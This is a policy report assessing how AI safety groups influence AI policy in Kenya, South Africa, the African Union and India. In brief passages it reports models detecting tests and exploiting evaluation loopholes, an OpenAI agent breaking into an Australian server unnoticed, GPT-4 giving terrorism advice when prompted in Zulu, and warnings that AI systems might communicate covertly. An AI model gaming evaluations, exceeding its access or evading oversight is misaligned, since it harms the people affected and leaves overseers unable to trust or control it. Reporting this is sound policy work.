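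ILINA could argue that it influenced the idea for the institute. Abungu co-wrote the African agenda paper, which called for an African AI safety institute in 2025, months before the committee expected its first full drafts. The rest of the evidence is weak. The paper proposed a continental institute, and the shared name shows little because "AI safety institute" is the ordinary term for such a body. There are also strong alternative sources for the idea. Britain founded the first institute and pays for the Kenyan drafting, and Kenya has belonged to the international network since 2024. Techpoint Africa does not report who proposed the institute, and no official's account has come to light. Britain's example is probably the simplest explanation, and on this evidence no outside group can claim credit.

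The same goes for the draft's rules on data work. The policy would set binding standards for the people who label data and moderate content, including pay benchmarks and mental health support. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had proposed stronger labour rules for labellers in 2023, but they wanted to make highly capable AI more expensive to build, while the draft bases its rules on workers' rights. Kenyan labour advocates did not need a paper on catastrophic risk to raise that issue.

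The policy would apply to foreign companies whose AI systems have "direct and foreseeable effects" on people or public interests in Kenya. A group of lawyers like ILINA's was well suited to comment on this clause. OpenAI's agent affected the Australian portal, for example, but the company could argue that nobody foresaw it. A lawyer could have used the form's box for suggested deletions to propose removing "and foreseeable".

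### The Cabinet committee and the Special Envoy

On 30 June 2026 President William Ruto's Cabinet set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on AI to lead the strategy and coordinate policy across ministries (Etyang, 2026, *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda*). None of the groups sits on it, which is normal for a Cabinet committee. In a commentary on its mandate, CIPIT thought the committee could settle disputes between ministries over money and authority. That makes the committee important to anyone who wants a budget for the safety institute, but a small group would have to reach it through a minister or the officials who prepare its papers.

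Philip Thigo, the president's Special Envoy on Technology, is one of the better routes to policymakers. He belongs to the government, so the scale does not apply to him. In January 2026, his office ran a session on AI with the Kenya School of Government for senior staff of the Cabinet's administration. His office's *TechPlomacy* (2026) reports that he also spoke to defence force leaders about misuse, bias and the erosion of human judgement.

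The same newsletter shows what else competes for his time. That month he or his staff also met the ambassadors of Denmark, Finland and Italy, French officials, Uber and the satellite company Planet, and chose 17 government AI projects from a list of 40. Trust and safety was one of the areas those projects covered. A group with a concrete proposal for one of them would probably get further with his office than one that wants to discuss superintelligence.

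Thigo also represented Kenya, a founding member, at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) dates the meeting to 21 November 2024. According to *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the state broadcaster KBC, Thigo called the network a way to advance AI safety science and set best practices. Some members were represented by a safety institute and others by a government office with a related mandate. Kenya seems to have been in the second group, since its own institute is still a proposal.

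Kenya's membership in the network is useful to a group in Nairobi because the group does not have to argue that testing advanced models is a proper subject for the government. It can ask what Kenya contributes to the network and who does the testing. There is no evidence that ILINA or any other group in Kenya played a part in the decision to join.

### The meeting at Daystar University

Frontier risk came closest to the policy process in September 2026, when officials and academics met at Daystar University to hear the findings of the International AI Safety Report 2026. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that, according to the findings, some models can tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Kenyan AI meetings usually cover very different subjects.

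Emmanuel Kata, who heads the ministry's ICT security directorate, represented the government. The British High Commissioner spoke about the two countries' partnership on AI safety. The university's vice chancellor, Laban Ayiro, said the risks of AI include misuse, malfunction, job losses and threats to human autonomy. He also asked the government to include private universities, such as Daystar, in its AI research.

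Kimaiyo does not say who organised the meeting and does not mention ILINA. Daystar hosted it, and the High Commission is a plausible co-organiser because it already pays for the policy. *School of Science Launches AI and Digital Trust Centre* (Oiro, 2026) reports that a High Commission adviser attended the January launch of Daystar's centre for AI and digital trust, where Mary Kerema, a senior ICT ministry official, was chief guest. This shows an existing connection but does not prove who organised the September meeting. An evaluator could ask for the invitation before crediting anyone with organising the meeting.

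Kata also said that the AI policy was at the validation stage and that public participation would begin after the ministry's two most senior figures had approved the draft. This is puzzling because the ministry had already asked for public comments in July and closed the call in August. He may have meant a second round on a revised text, or the newspaper may have shortened what he said.

### Where the groups stand

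The table rates each group on the five-step scale, once for AI policy in general and once for frontier risk. "None shown" means no public document supports a score.

| Group | Best evidence | AI policy | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| KICTANet | Lead implementing partner for the AI policy, in iAfrica's report | Step 3 | None shown |
| Research ICT Africa | Working group on the strategy, in the Government of Kenya's list; Orembo's seat on the policy committee | Step 3 | None shown |
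| CIPIT | Legal expert and working group member on the strategy, in the same list | Step 3 | None shown |
| CIPESA | Written comments on the draft policy, in Kambua's summary | Step 2 | None shown |
| Daystar University | Hosted the September meeting, where its vice chancellor spoke before an official, in Kimaiyo's report | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| ILINA Program | None in Kenyan policy documents | None shown | None shown |

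CIPESA's rating of step 2 is generous, because the ministry consulted it only in the sense that it consulted everybody. A reply or a meeting would be better evidence. The three organisations at step 3 have drafting seats, but nothing public links any of them to a particular sentence, so none qualifies for step 4 yet. All three are responsible-AI institutes or digital-rights bodies, and the only group with a score on frontier risk is a university that was not founded to work on it.

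ILINA's people publish research and speak in public, but step 1 requires officials in the audience, and no event programme found so far shows any. The search also found no drafting seat, submission on the bill or the policy, or adopted proposal. The committee's membership is not public, and a longer search might find a submission. All comments on the policy went to the same committee, so an evaluator could ask it for the list. Private conversations between Abungu and an official would leave no trace.

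A more charitable view is that ILINA is a training programme and should be judged as one. If a former fellow is drafting rules for the safety institute in 2030, the programme will have succeeded even if ILINA never made a submission. This view is reasonable, and ILINA could test it by publishing how many of its alumni work in African governments.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. If ILINA kept to its earlier timetable, the two-week consultation in July and August 2026 fell in the middle of its seminars, and fellows normally do their own research from September to November. If Kata was right that there will be a second round of comments, it could come at a better time. A single fellow could use the ministry's form to propose that the institute's incident tracking cover AI systems that act without authorisation.

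## Working with South Africa, Nigeria and the African Union

Kenya's draft AI policy would create a national safety institute, but most African governments could not staff one. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the hardware for testing the largest open models would cost no more than $300,000, which a ministry could probably fund once. It is harder to recruit a dozen people who can run the tests and to pay them enough to stay. Orembo and Segun and colleagues therefore suggest that African states share one institute.

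Small groups that work regionally can meet several ministers at one event, and a government that ignores a charity in its own capital may listen to a continental council. But regional bodies mostly advise, so national ministries and parliaments still have to act. A text that dozens of governments can accept is also usually vague.

The African Union, which includes every African state, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Only six African countries had a national strategy of their own at the time, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. The continental strategy's first phase ends in 2026, and AI safety groups can prepare for a midterm review due in 2027.

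### The Brookings brief

In April 2025 a summit in Kigali endorsed an Africa AI Council. The idea came from Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments that promotes digital development and is separate from the African Union. A month later Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo published a Brookings brief on what the Council should do about safety. Wiaterek is a co-founder of CASA, and Abungu coordinates ILINA.

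The proposal had two stages. The Council would first convene a temporary working group of African AI safety experts to write a common position on AI risks, advise the Council and speak for it at international meetings. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI models used on the continent meet safety standards, study how the risks differ between countries, and help governments build their own units. Once those units could do the testing, the task force would become a place for them to compare results.

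Their best evidence for testing in Africa is that a model's safeguards are easier to bypass in languages with little training data. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Frontier-risk groups worry about this kind of misuse, and testing only in English would miss it. The three give no comparable result for a newer model. Their brief mentions human extinction in one sentence and gives much more space to sovereignty, meaning Africa's ability to assess AI for itself.

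A minister's adviser might notice two weaknesses in the brief. It lists ILINA among the centres the task force could build on without mentioning that Abungu runs it. The suggestion is reasonable, since few such centres exist, but a line of disclosure would have been easy to add. The three also write that Africa is excluded from discussions in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although Kenya was a founding member and Thigo had attended the first meeting six months earlier.

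### What the Africa AI Council has done since

The Council is operating, but it started slowly. ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council* reported that Smart Africa would present the 15 members at the Kigali summit. Smart Africa named them seven months later, on 18 November, in a press release that allAfrica carried as *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven are ministers, including William Kabogo of Kenya and Bosun Tijani of Nigeria. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria. South Africa has no minister on the Council, and no member comes from a frontier-risk group.

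The Africa AI Council's members first met online. They discussed a roadmap and whether to set up specialised technical teams, according to a report by Algeria's Ennahar Online, *وزير البريد يشارك في اجتماع تنصيب مجلس إفريقيا للذكاء الاصطناعي*. They met in person in March 2026, on the sidelines of a telecoms trade show in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) mentions progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships but lists no decisions.

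By December 2026 the Council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). None is dedicated to safety. The call for members, *Smart Africa Launches Africa AI Council to Drive Continental AI Strategy* (2025), defined the governance group's field as regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics, so that group may cover part of it. There is no public evidence that it has taken up testing or frontier risk.

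On that record, the Council has adopted neither of the brief's recommendations. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo published the brief in May 2025, and nominations for the working groups stayed open until 12 September. Smart Africa therefore had several months to add a seventh group, so timing does not explain why the recommendations were not adopted.

The Council's plans suggest a better explanation. Walid Naffati, a Council member, summarised them in *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé*, published on THD, the news site he runs. They centre on a fund for African AI, with $500 million for specialised investment funds, $200 million for co-investment, $200 million for innovation challenges and $100 million for technical assistance. Naffati also gives estimates that the continent will need about 900 megawatts of computing capacity for AI by 2030 and $9 billion for data centres.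 His summary does not mention safety. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo had expected the Council to avoid regulation-heavy positions.

They had also argued that a regional task force could act faster than individual governments, which might need 12 to 24 months or longer to build AI governance. The Council took about 20 months to go from its endorsement in Kigali to a programme for helping its working groups, and that programme had no start date. Speed is therefore a poor argument for working regionally, though the shortage of specialists is still a good one.

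Another difficulty is that Google and Microsoft have seats on the Council, so a task force under it would test products made by the Council's own members. This matters less while the Council only gives advice, but a group that wants independent testing should ask who would choose the models and who would publish the results.

The Council's plans still leave some room for smaller requests. The new programme, the AI Leaders Collective, will bring researchers and officials together for short projects, each on one question from a working group. A suitable question would be how a health ministry should test a model in Hausa before clinics use it. Testing hardware would cost 0.3 per cent of the money for technical assistance, at the highest price Ireri and colleagues give. Governments could also attach conditions to public money for data centres, such as the duty to report large training runs that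 Abungu, Malonza and Adan proposed for public supercomputers in India.

Groups that want a more critical forum have another choice in APiAC, a six-member council that will advise governments on the public interest in AI. Capital FM reported its launch in October 2026. The council's founders complained that people in strategy meetings knew a lot about investment and regulation but little about what AI meant for ordinary citizens. None of the six members comes from an AI safety group, and the council will have no power to regulate.

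### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The University of Cape Town's Hub is the closest equivalent on the continent to the task force in the brief, although no government has given it that role. It opened in September 2025, and AI4D, the British and Canadian programme that funds it, announced the launch on 12 November in *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). The announcement quotes Okolo, who said that the Hub would let Africa define AI safety for itself, and a director general from Britain's technology department, but no African official.

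UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists an ambitious set of planned programmes:

- two courses at honours level, which in South Africa is a year of study after a first degree
- red-teaming workshops, fellowships and quarterly hackathons
- a curriculum in "AI diplomacy" for African policymakers
- 20 research places, 15 of them for honours students

The Hub also offers governments quick research on request, help at international safety forums and support for their delegations, according to the UCT AI Initiative's *Policy & Governance Work*. Delegation support would be useful to small countries, whose delegates may have nobody at home to explain a technical paper before a vote.

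The record of what the Hub has delivered is much shorter. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) mentions the launch event and a study of AI-related harms to women and girls. The study's researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to develop a classification and register of these harms, mainly in South Africa and India. The study addresses deployment risk, and a register of real cases could be more useful to a ministry than another set of principles. No source so far shows that the Hub has taught the diplomacy curriculum or that a government has used its research service.

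Jonathan Shock, one of the Hub's leaders, took part in a roundtable on safe and trusted AI with Thigo in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). Thigo warned about systems that extract African data and make the continent dependent. Appearing with an official puts the Hub at step 1 on AI policy. The published summary does not show that anyone discussed biological attack or loss of control, so the Hub has no score on frontier risk.

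### The Global Center's claims of influence

The Global Center, which leads the Hub with the university, has a much longer record of working with officials. It reports a team of 13, more than 70 speaking engagements and over 45 publications in a year. It added questions about AI to a national survey of 3,095 South Africans and found that about two-thirds had a very limited understanding of the term. Ministries can use such findings regardless of their views on AI safety.

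Some of the Global Center on AI Governance's claims go further than the evidence for them. It reports 16 appointments to "national and regional technical advisory bodies and academic positions". It names seven bodies outside universities, including a UN working group, the World Economic Forum, a professional association for computing and a task team of W20, the G20's advisory group on women. The positions are real, but none is on a committee of an African government.

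The Center's training for South Africa's Information Regulator, which enforces data protection law, is better documented. The Center published a training playbook for the regulator in July 2025, and its annual report has a photograph of a researcher opening a session in Johannesburg. The playbook and related toolkit cover accountability, impact assessments, monitoring and disputes. Google commissioned the work, and the regulator oversees how companies like Google use personal data, so officials have a reason to ask who chose the topics.

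The Center also runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. The members met at India's AI summit in February 2026 to discuss infrastructure, governance, regulation and safety, but the meeting was closed, so outsiders cannot tell what they meant by safety. A secretariat usually helps set the agenda and knows which officials are responsive, so this role probably gives the Center its most useful access to policymakers.

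Fola Adeleke, the Center's executive director, writes that it will "keep working closely" with the government on South Africa's own AI strategy, but he does not name a department, committee or document. The annual report lists the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation as a funder, which suggests a working relationship, but the communications department wrote the national AI policy.

The strongest evidence of drafting comes from AI4D rather than the Center's list of appointments. AI4D calls Rachel Adams, the Center's chief executive, a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy. The strategy includes a principle that everyone in Africa should enjoy safety and security, and the Hub cites it as a basis for its work. The Center's report implies that its second year began in March 2025, which suggests it was a few months old when the Union adopted the strategy. Adams probably had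 the drafting role in her own right, and the credit belongs more to her than to the Center.

| Claim | Best evidence | AI policy | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments to national and regional bodies | Names of seven bodies, none belonging to an African government | None shown for an African government | None shown |
| Training for the Information Regulator | Playbook and photograph, both from the Center | Step 2 | None shown |
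| Secretariat of the policymaker network | List of member countries and the Center's account of the meeting | Step 2 | None shown |
| Close work on South Africa's strategy | Adeleke's statement and a government funder | Step 2 at most | None shown |
| Adams as a drafter of the African Union strategy | Description by AI4D, which funds the Center | Step 3, for Adams | None shown |

None of these reaches step 4. The Center's Global Index on Responsible AI comes closest in one respect, because the governments of Australia and New Zealand have cited it, but citing the index as a source is different from adopting a proposal.

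The Center also asks governments for different things than a frontier-risk group would. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* recommends regular regional reviews of the evidence, including evidence on safety and testing, and a collection of good practices. It advises the UN against detailed, prescriptive rules, so that African countries can design their own. A group that wants binding limits on dangerous models would find the reviews and good practices helpful, but the advice against prescriptive rules less so. The two could still work together on testing, perhaps through the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which the Center helped to found, but none of the network's 15 member organisations is a frontier-risk group.

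### AI Safety South Africa and AI Safety Nigeria

AI Safety South Africa and AI Safety Nigeria have no comparable record of working with officials. AI Safety South Africa trains researchers, and the closest it has come to policy work is the joint workshop with the Policy Innovation Lab and the end-of-year talk on the EU's AI Act. No public document shows that an official heard the talk. AI Safety Nigeria offers policymakers guidance, but there is no sign yet that any have accepted it. The group is young and has appealed for money on Manifund, so it probably has little to spare for policy work.

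Neither group has a score for AI policy or frontier risk on the five-step scale. Comparing them with the Global Center is a little unfair, since a training group can succeed without meeting a minister. But the comparison shows that African organisations have so far gained access to government through work on data protection, rights and general AI strategy.

A briefing from AI Safety Nigeria to Tijani's staff could be useful to both the Nigerian government and the Africa AI Council, because he is Nigeria's digital economy minister and a member of the council. According to Brookings, Nigeria also sent a representative to advise on the 2025 International AI Safety Report. That person has already had to consider biological attack and loss of control, and would be a better first contact than a minister's office that receives hundreds of letters.

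### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa had been working on an AI policy for two years before it published the draft with the invented references. The communications department released a discussion document in April 2024 and later a policy framework for comment. In an interview reported in *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2025), the minister blamed the delay on the number of stages. Officials have to work the comments into the text, then take it through a group of ministers and the full Cabinet before it can go to Parliament. A safety group's proposal has to remain in the text through all these stages.

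The 2026 draft proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board and an AI Regulatory Authority, along with tax breaks and grants for companies, according to CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. The Cabinet had approved the draft for publication by 1 April, so neither the department nor the Cabinet noticed the false references before outsiders found them.

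News24 may not have been the only one to notice the nonexistent sources. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reports that the activist Zackie Achmat published part of a letter listing six of them. It is unclear who wrote the letter or when the department received it. If it arrived before News24's article, the letter writer deserves some of the credit for the withdrawal, and the case for News24's influence is slightly weaker.

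Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, 16 days into the draft's 60-day comment period. Cabinet approved it in early June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported, and the notice appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The deadline for comments had been 10 June, so the draft was formally open for comment for the full 60 days.

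It is not known whether the Global Center, the Hub, AI Safety South Africa or Research ICT Africa sent comments. None has come to light, but that means little because few organisations file in the first fortnight of a two-month consultation, and any group still writing on 26 April had an obvious reason to stop.

The revised policy has also been delayed. In May the department planned to publish it in January 2027, but by September Malatsi was promising a new draft by March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). The Global Center plans a series of events with Google on the policy's priorities, so it is likely to have some input before the text is published. AI Safety South Africa could ask to speak at one of these events, which would at least let it meet officials.

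None of the three bodies that CNA describes in South Africa's withdrawn draft policy was a testing institute. A regulatory authority without technical staff would have to rely on what companies tell it about their models, and the three new institutions would compete for the same few experts. If the bodies return in March, a safety group could propose that the authority share a testing team with neighbouring countries. This would need only a clause in the policy and would not have to wait for the Africa AI Council.

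## Getting frontier risk into Indian AI policy

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) included outsiders on the committee that drafted its national AI guidance, whereas South Africa's communications department asked outsiders for comments after writing its draft AI policy. MeitY named the eleven-member committee in July 2025, with Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, as chairman. The committee's report, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, came out that November and includes a passage on loss of control over AI systems, although none of the members belonged to a frontier-risk group.

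### The drafting committee

Ravindran had already sat on the subcommittee that prepared a first draft, part of an AI advisory group the government set up in 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser. MeitY published that draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. Two others from the subcommittee, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, joined him on the new committee, which had to review the submissions and write the final version.

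Five of the eleven members were officials from MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission (the government's main AI programme) or the telecoms department. Sharma co-founded iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry, and Rahul Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal. Kalika Bali advises the Mission and works at Microsoft Research. Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty are fellows of NITI Aayog, the government's think tank. Mohanty was previously a fellow at Carnegie India, the Delhi arm of an American foreign policy institute, where he wrote about AI safety institutes.

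The notes to the Guidelines indicate how much influence such a seat can bring. They cite a paper on incident reporting that Ravindran had not yet published, two papers by the telecoms official Avinash Agarwal, a blog post by Matthan, an iSPIRT FAQ, and several pieces by Mohanty. In July 2025 Mohanty told The Economic Times that India needed its own framework for AI risk. The committee recommended one, and the notes cite the interview. The committee also cites his April 2025 paper on making voluntary measures work, published by IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), in recommending such measures.

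This is better evidence of influence than any group in Kenya or South Africa has, because the proposals came first and the official text both resembles them and names their source. But a ministry that wanted light regulation would probably have chosen voluntary measures anyway, and the acknowledgement comes from a committee on which Mohanty sat. Still, hardly any of the 2,500 people and organisations that sent submissions have evidence this clear.

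### Loss of control in the Guidelines

The committee sorted AI risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and national security. On loss of control, it warned that advanced systems might in future set up covert ways of communicating, or work together in ways that make security problems worse. It recommended that people be able to review or override what an AI system does at critical decision points. For systems that act too fast for that, such as those that trade shares, it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. It also recommended regular testing, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors.

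Two notes cite work that frontier-risk researchers abroad would know well. One cites a July 2025 RAND paper on preparing for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. The other cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart and colleagues to support a sentence about machines outperforming people at research and creative work within a decade. The RAND paper came out in the month the ministry formed the committee, so someone involved in the drafting was reading new work on the subject or had a colleague who was. None of the notes cites an Indian frontier-risk group.

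The passage holds up fairly well against the Medicare breach, because measures such as audit trails and built-in limits might have caught or stopped OpenAI's agent. The committee also recommended a national incident database, so its definition of an AI incident matters. The main text uses the OECD's definition, under which an incident has to lead to a specific harm. The glossary is broader and covers a system that "behaves unpredictably, potentially causing harm". An agent that broke into a server and did almost no damage would clearly count under the glossary but might not under the main text. An older Indian rule requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, but a victim has to notice the intrusion first, which Services Australia failed to do.

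The rest of the document is less encouraging for frontier-risk groups. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee wanted India to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, which would put no duty on a company still testing a model internally. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, and it advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals unless necessary. It also wanted regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" and the national risk framework to rest on evidence of harm. That is sensible for credit scoring, which has already harmed people, but it means that the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened yet scores close to zero until it is too late. None of the six categories mentions biological or chemical attack.

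### Who can claim the AI Safety Institute

In June 2024, Carnegie India published *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, in which Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) made a case for an Indian institute. They argued that the IndiaAI Mission already had a safety component, that industry would probably support an institute because national testing capacity could prevent burdensome rules, and that an institute would keep India in international discussions of AI safety. They ended by asking only that the government convene a "strategic dialogue on the need" for one.

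The institute that the drafting committee described 17 months later has much in common with this. It would do research, draft standards, test systems, train officials and represent India abroad, while sector regulators kept the power to enforce. Most AI safety institutes share these features, so the differences are more informative. Mohanty and Bharadwaj wrote about frontier models, and pointed out that Britain's institute had already tested five. The committee's list of tasks has much more on bias, fairness, explainability, privacy and labour, and does not single out frontier models for testing.

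The government decided to create the institute before the drafting committee existed. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government said in December 2024 that it had held a consultation on the institute's scope and operating model. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced the institute on 31 January 2025, about half a year before the committee was formed. Of the essay and Mohanty's committee seat, only the essay could therefore explain the decision.

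The essay came seven months before the announcement, so it could have influenced the government's plan, and the consultation resembles the dialogue that Mohanty and Bharadwaj had asked for. But the essay contains no distinctive design that could be traced in the plan. It does not propose the "hub and spoke" model the government chose, in which universities and companies take on projects for a central body. The essay also lists many other possible influences. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU had all set up institutes, and India had signed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. India had also joined the ministerial statement at Seoul, which Mohanty and Bharadwaj took as a sign that the political appetite was already there. No official has publicly credited the essay, and the Guidelines cite other work by Mohanty but not this piece.

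Carnegie India may have contributed, and its staff may have attended the consultation, but the evidence doesn't confirm either. The government described the participants only by type, so an attendance list would help an evaluator more than rereading the essay.

### What the institute has

Nearly two years after the announcement, it is unclear whether the institute exists. The committee called it "recently established" in November 2025, and the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as at work in March 2026. In May the ministry advertised for a director, according to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece by Rudra Chaudhuri, who co-wrote one of the Carnegie India papers that the committee cites. In October *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief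 operating officer, as saying that the Mission had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI and would add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute. In late November unnamed officials told NDTV that an AI safety institute was "being considered" (*AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*).

These accounts are consistent if the institute has so far been a name for research projects that the Mission pays universities to do. Earlier rounds of those projects covered subjects such as explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. But the institute may not have a director for groups to brief, since no appointment has come to light.

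The institute has no published budget of its own either. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government had set aside about 103 billion rupees over five years for the whole Mission, which spent 192 million rupees in its first year. The government cut the second-year budget from 20 billion to 8 billion in its revised estimate, and the third-year budget is 10 billion, a little over $100 million. The first-year spending, revised second-year budget and third-year budget add up to about 18 per cent of the five-year total.

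Money for testing is probably not the obstacle. The hardware is cheap next to these sums, and the Mission's shared computing capacity has grown to more than 45,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. But the Mission has lacked people in charge. Its chief executive's post was vacant after Abhishek Singh, a member of the drafting committee, left the ministry. According to Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO*, his successor, Saurabh Vijay, also runs the national identity authority.

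Access to frontier models has gone to a different body, India's cybersecurity agency CERT-In. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that in July 2026 India was negotiating with the United States for a place in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, to help test India's critical digital infrastructure. By November CERT-In had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Officials said they would start slowly, so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". CERT-In mainly wants to use the model to find weaknesses in Indian systems. This is useful for defence but, unlike the British institute's testing, it doesn't give the government an independent opinion on whether a model is safe.

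Chaudhuri wants the government to treat the institute as seriously as it once treated atomic energy and space research. He writes that no Indian body works solely on testing the models that reach Indian users, and that officers ask how they can tell whether a model is suitable for the armed forces. His argument should appeal to a government that dislikes depending on others' standards, and the defence ministry may be keener than MeitY to use the institute. But the ministry would also be less open, so a small civil society group might lobby for an institute that then publishes very little.

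### The working group and the Chennai conclave

Ravindran also chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI for the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. His co-chair was Yoichi Iida of Japan. On 11 December 2025 CeRAI and the working group held a preparatory conclave at IIT Madras. Digital India's official notice, *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*, describes it as a joint event of CeRAI and the IndiaAI Mission, with a closed meeting of the working group on the same day.

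CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) sets out two subjects for discussion. The first was an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of datasets, benchmarks, testing tools and governance protocols, mainly for countries in the global south. The second was how to turn governance principles into procedures that those countries could carry out. Each subject had a public panel and a closed roundtable for about 20 people in person and others online. An IndiaAI Mission official who had sat on the drafting committee was to moderate the second panel.

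The programme lists possible panellists from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The Indian names came from universities, large companies and responsible-AI institutes, and none came from an Indian frontier-risk group. The organisers had not confirmed the panels when they published the programme, so some of the people listed may not have taken part. Still, the list suggests that the organisers expected to find expertise on frontier models in the companies that build them and in a foreign government.

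If the commons had produced Indian tests of model safety, the institute could have used them. Ten months later Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", Ayush reports. Chaudhuri wrote in the same month that work on Indian benchmarks was under way. Both may be right, since a ministry that wants to test a model today can do little with an unfinished benchmark.

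### The New Delhi commitments

The summit followed earlier ones at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Researchers for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) traced a shift from the existential risks that dominated at Bletchley to AI's effects on ordinary life. The main promise from companies in New Delhi, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, fits that shift. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed it, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

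The companies made two voluntary commitments. The first is to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the ministry's aim of informing policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The second commitment is to strengthen their evaluations of how models perform in different languages and settings. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that signatories keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

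The word "frontier" in the title therefore describes the companies more than the risks. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. The two New Delhi commitments don't cover this, so a company could honour both without ever testing whether its model helps someone make a pathogen or ignores its operator's instructions.

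The commitment on languages could still be useful against frontier risk. Safeguards can fail outside English, as GPT-4's did in Zulu, so checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Hindi or Tamil is frontier-safety work. But as the commitment is worded, a company could also meet it by checking only whether the model writes good Tamil, which doesn't test the safeguards. An Indian group with a few native speakers and a small budget could run the refusal tests and publish the results.

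Civil society groups have claimed some credit for the commitment. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it a testament to years of research and advocacy. Jhalak Kakkar, one of the paper's four co-authors, was on CeRAI's list of possible panellists for Chennai. The claim is plausible, but it comes from advocates, not officials. A strong rival explanation is that the Indian government was already building its own translation service, Bhashini, and wanted AI to work in Indian languages for development reasons.

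### What AI Safety Connect changed

AI Safety Connect, an international organisation, holds meetings on frontier safety at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly. It ran three events in New Delhi. The first, on the Tuesday, was a full day of panels, demonstrations and a closed workshop, with an address by the Dutch prime minister.

AI Safety Connect held the second event, an evening at the Imperial Hotel, with DGA Group, a consultancy. Lokmat Times' *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* (2026), which carries the organisers' own account, lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the American government's AI standards centre. Mohanty moderated a panel. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the commitments the minister had announced a few hours earlier, but objected that they did not yet address how companies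 assess risks before release or who holds companies to account afterwards.

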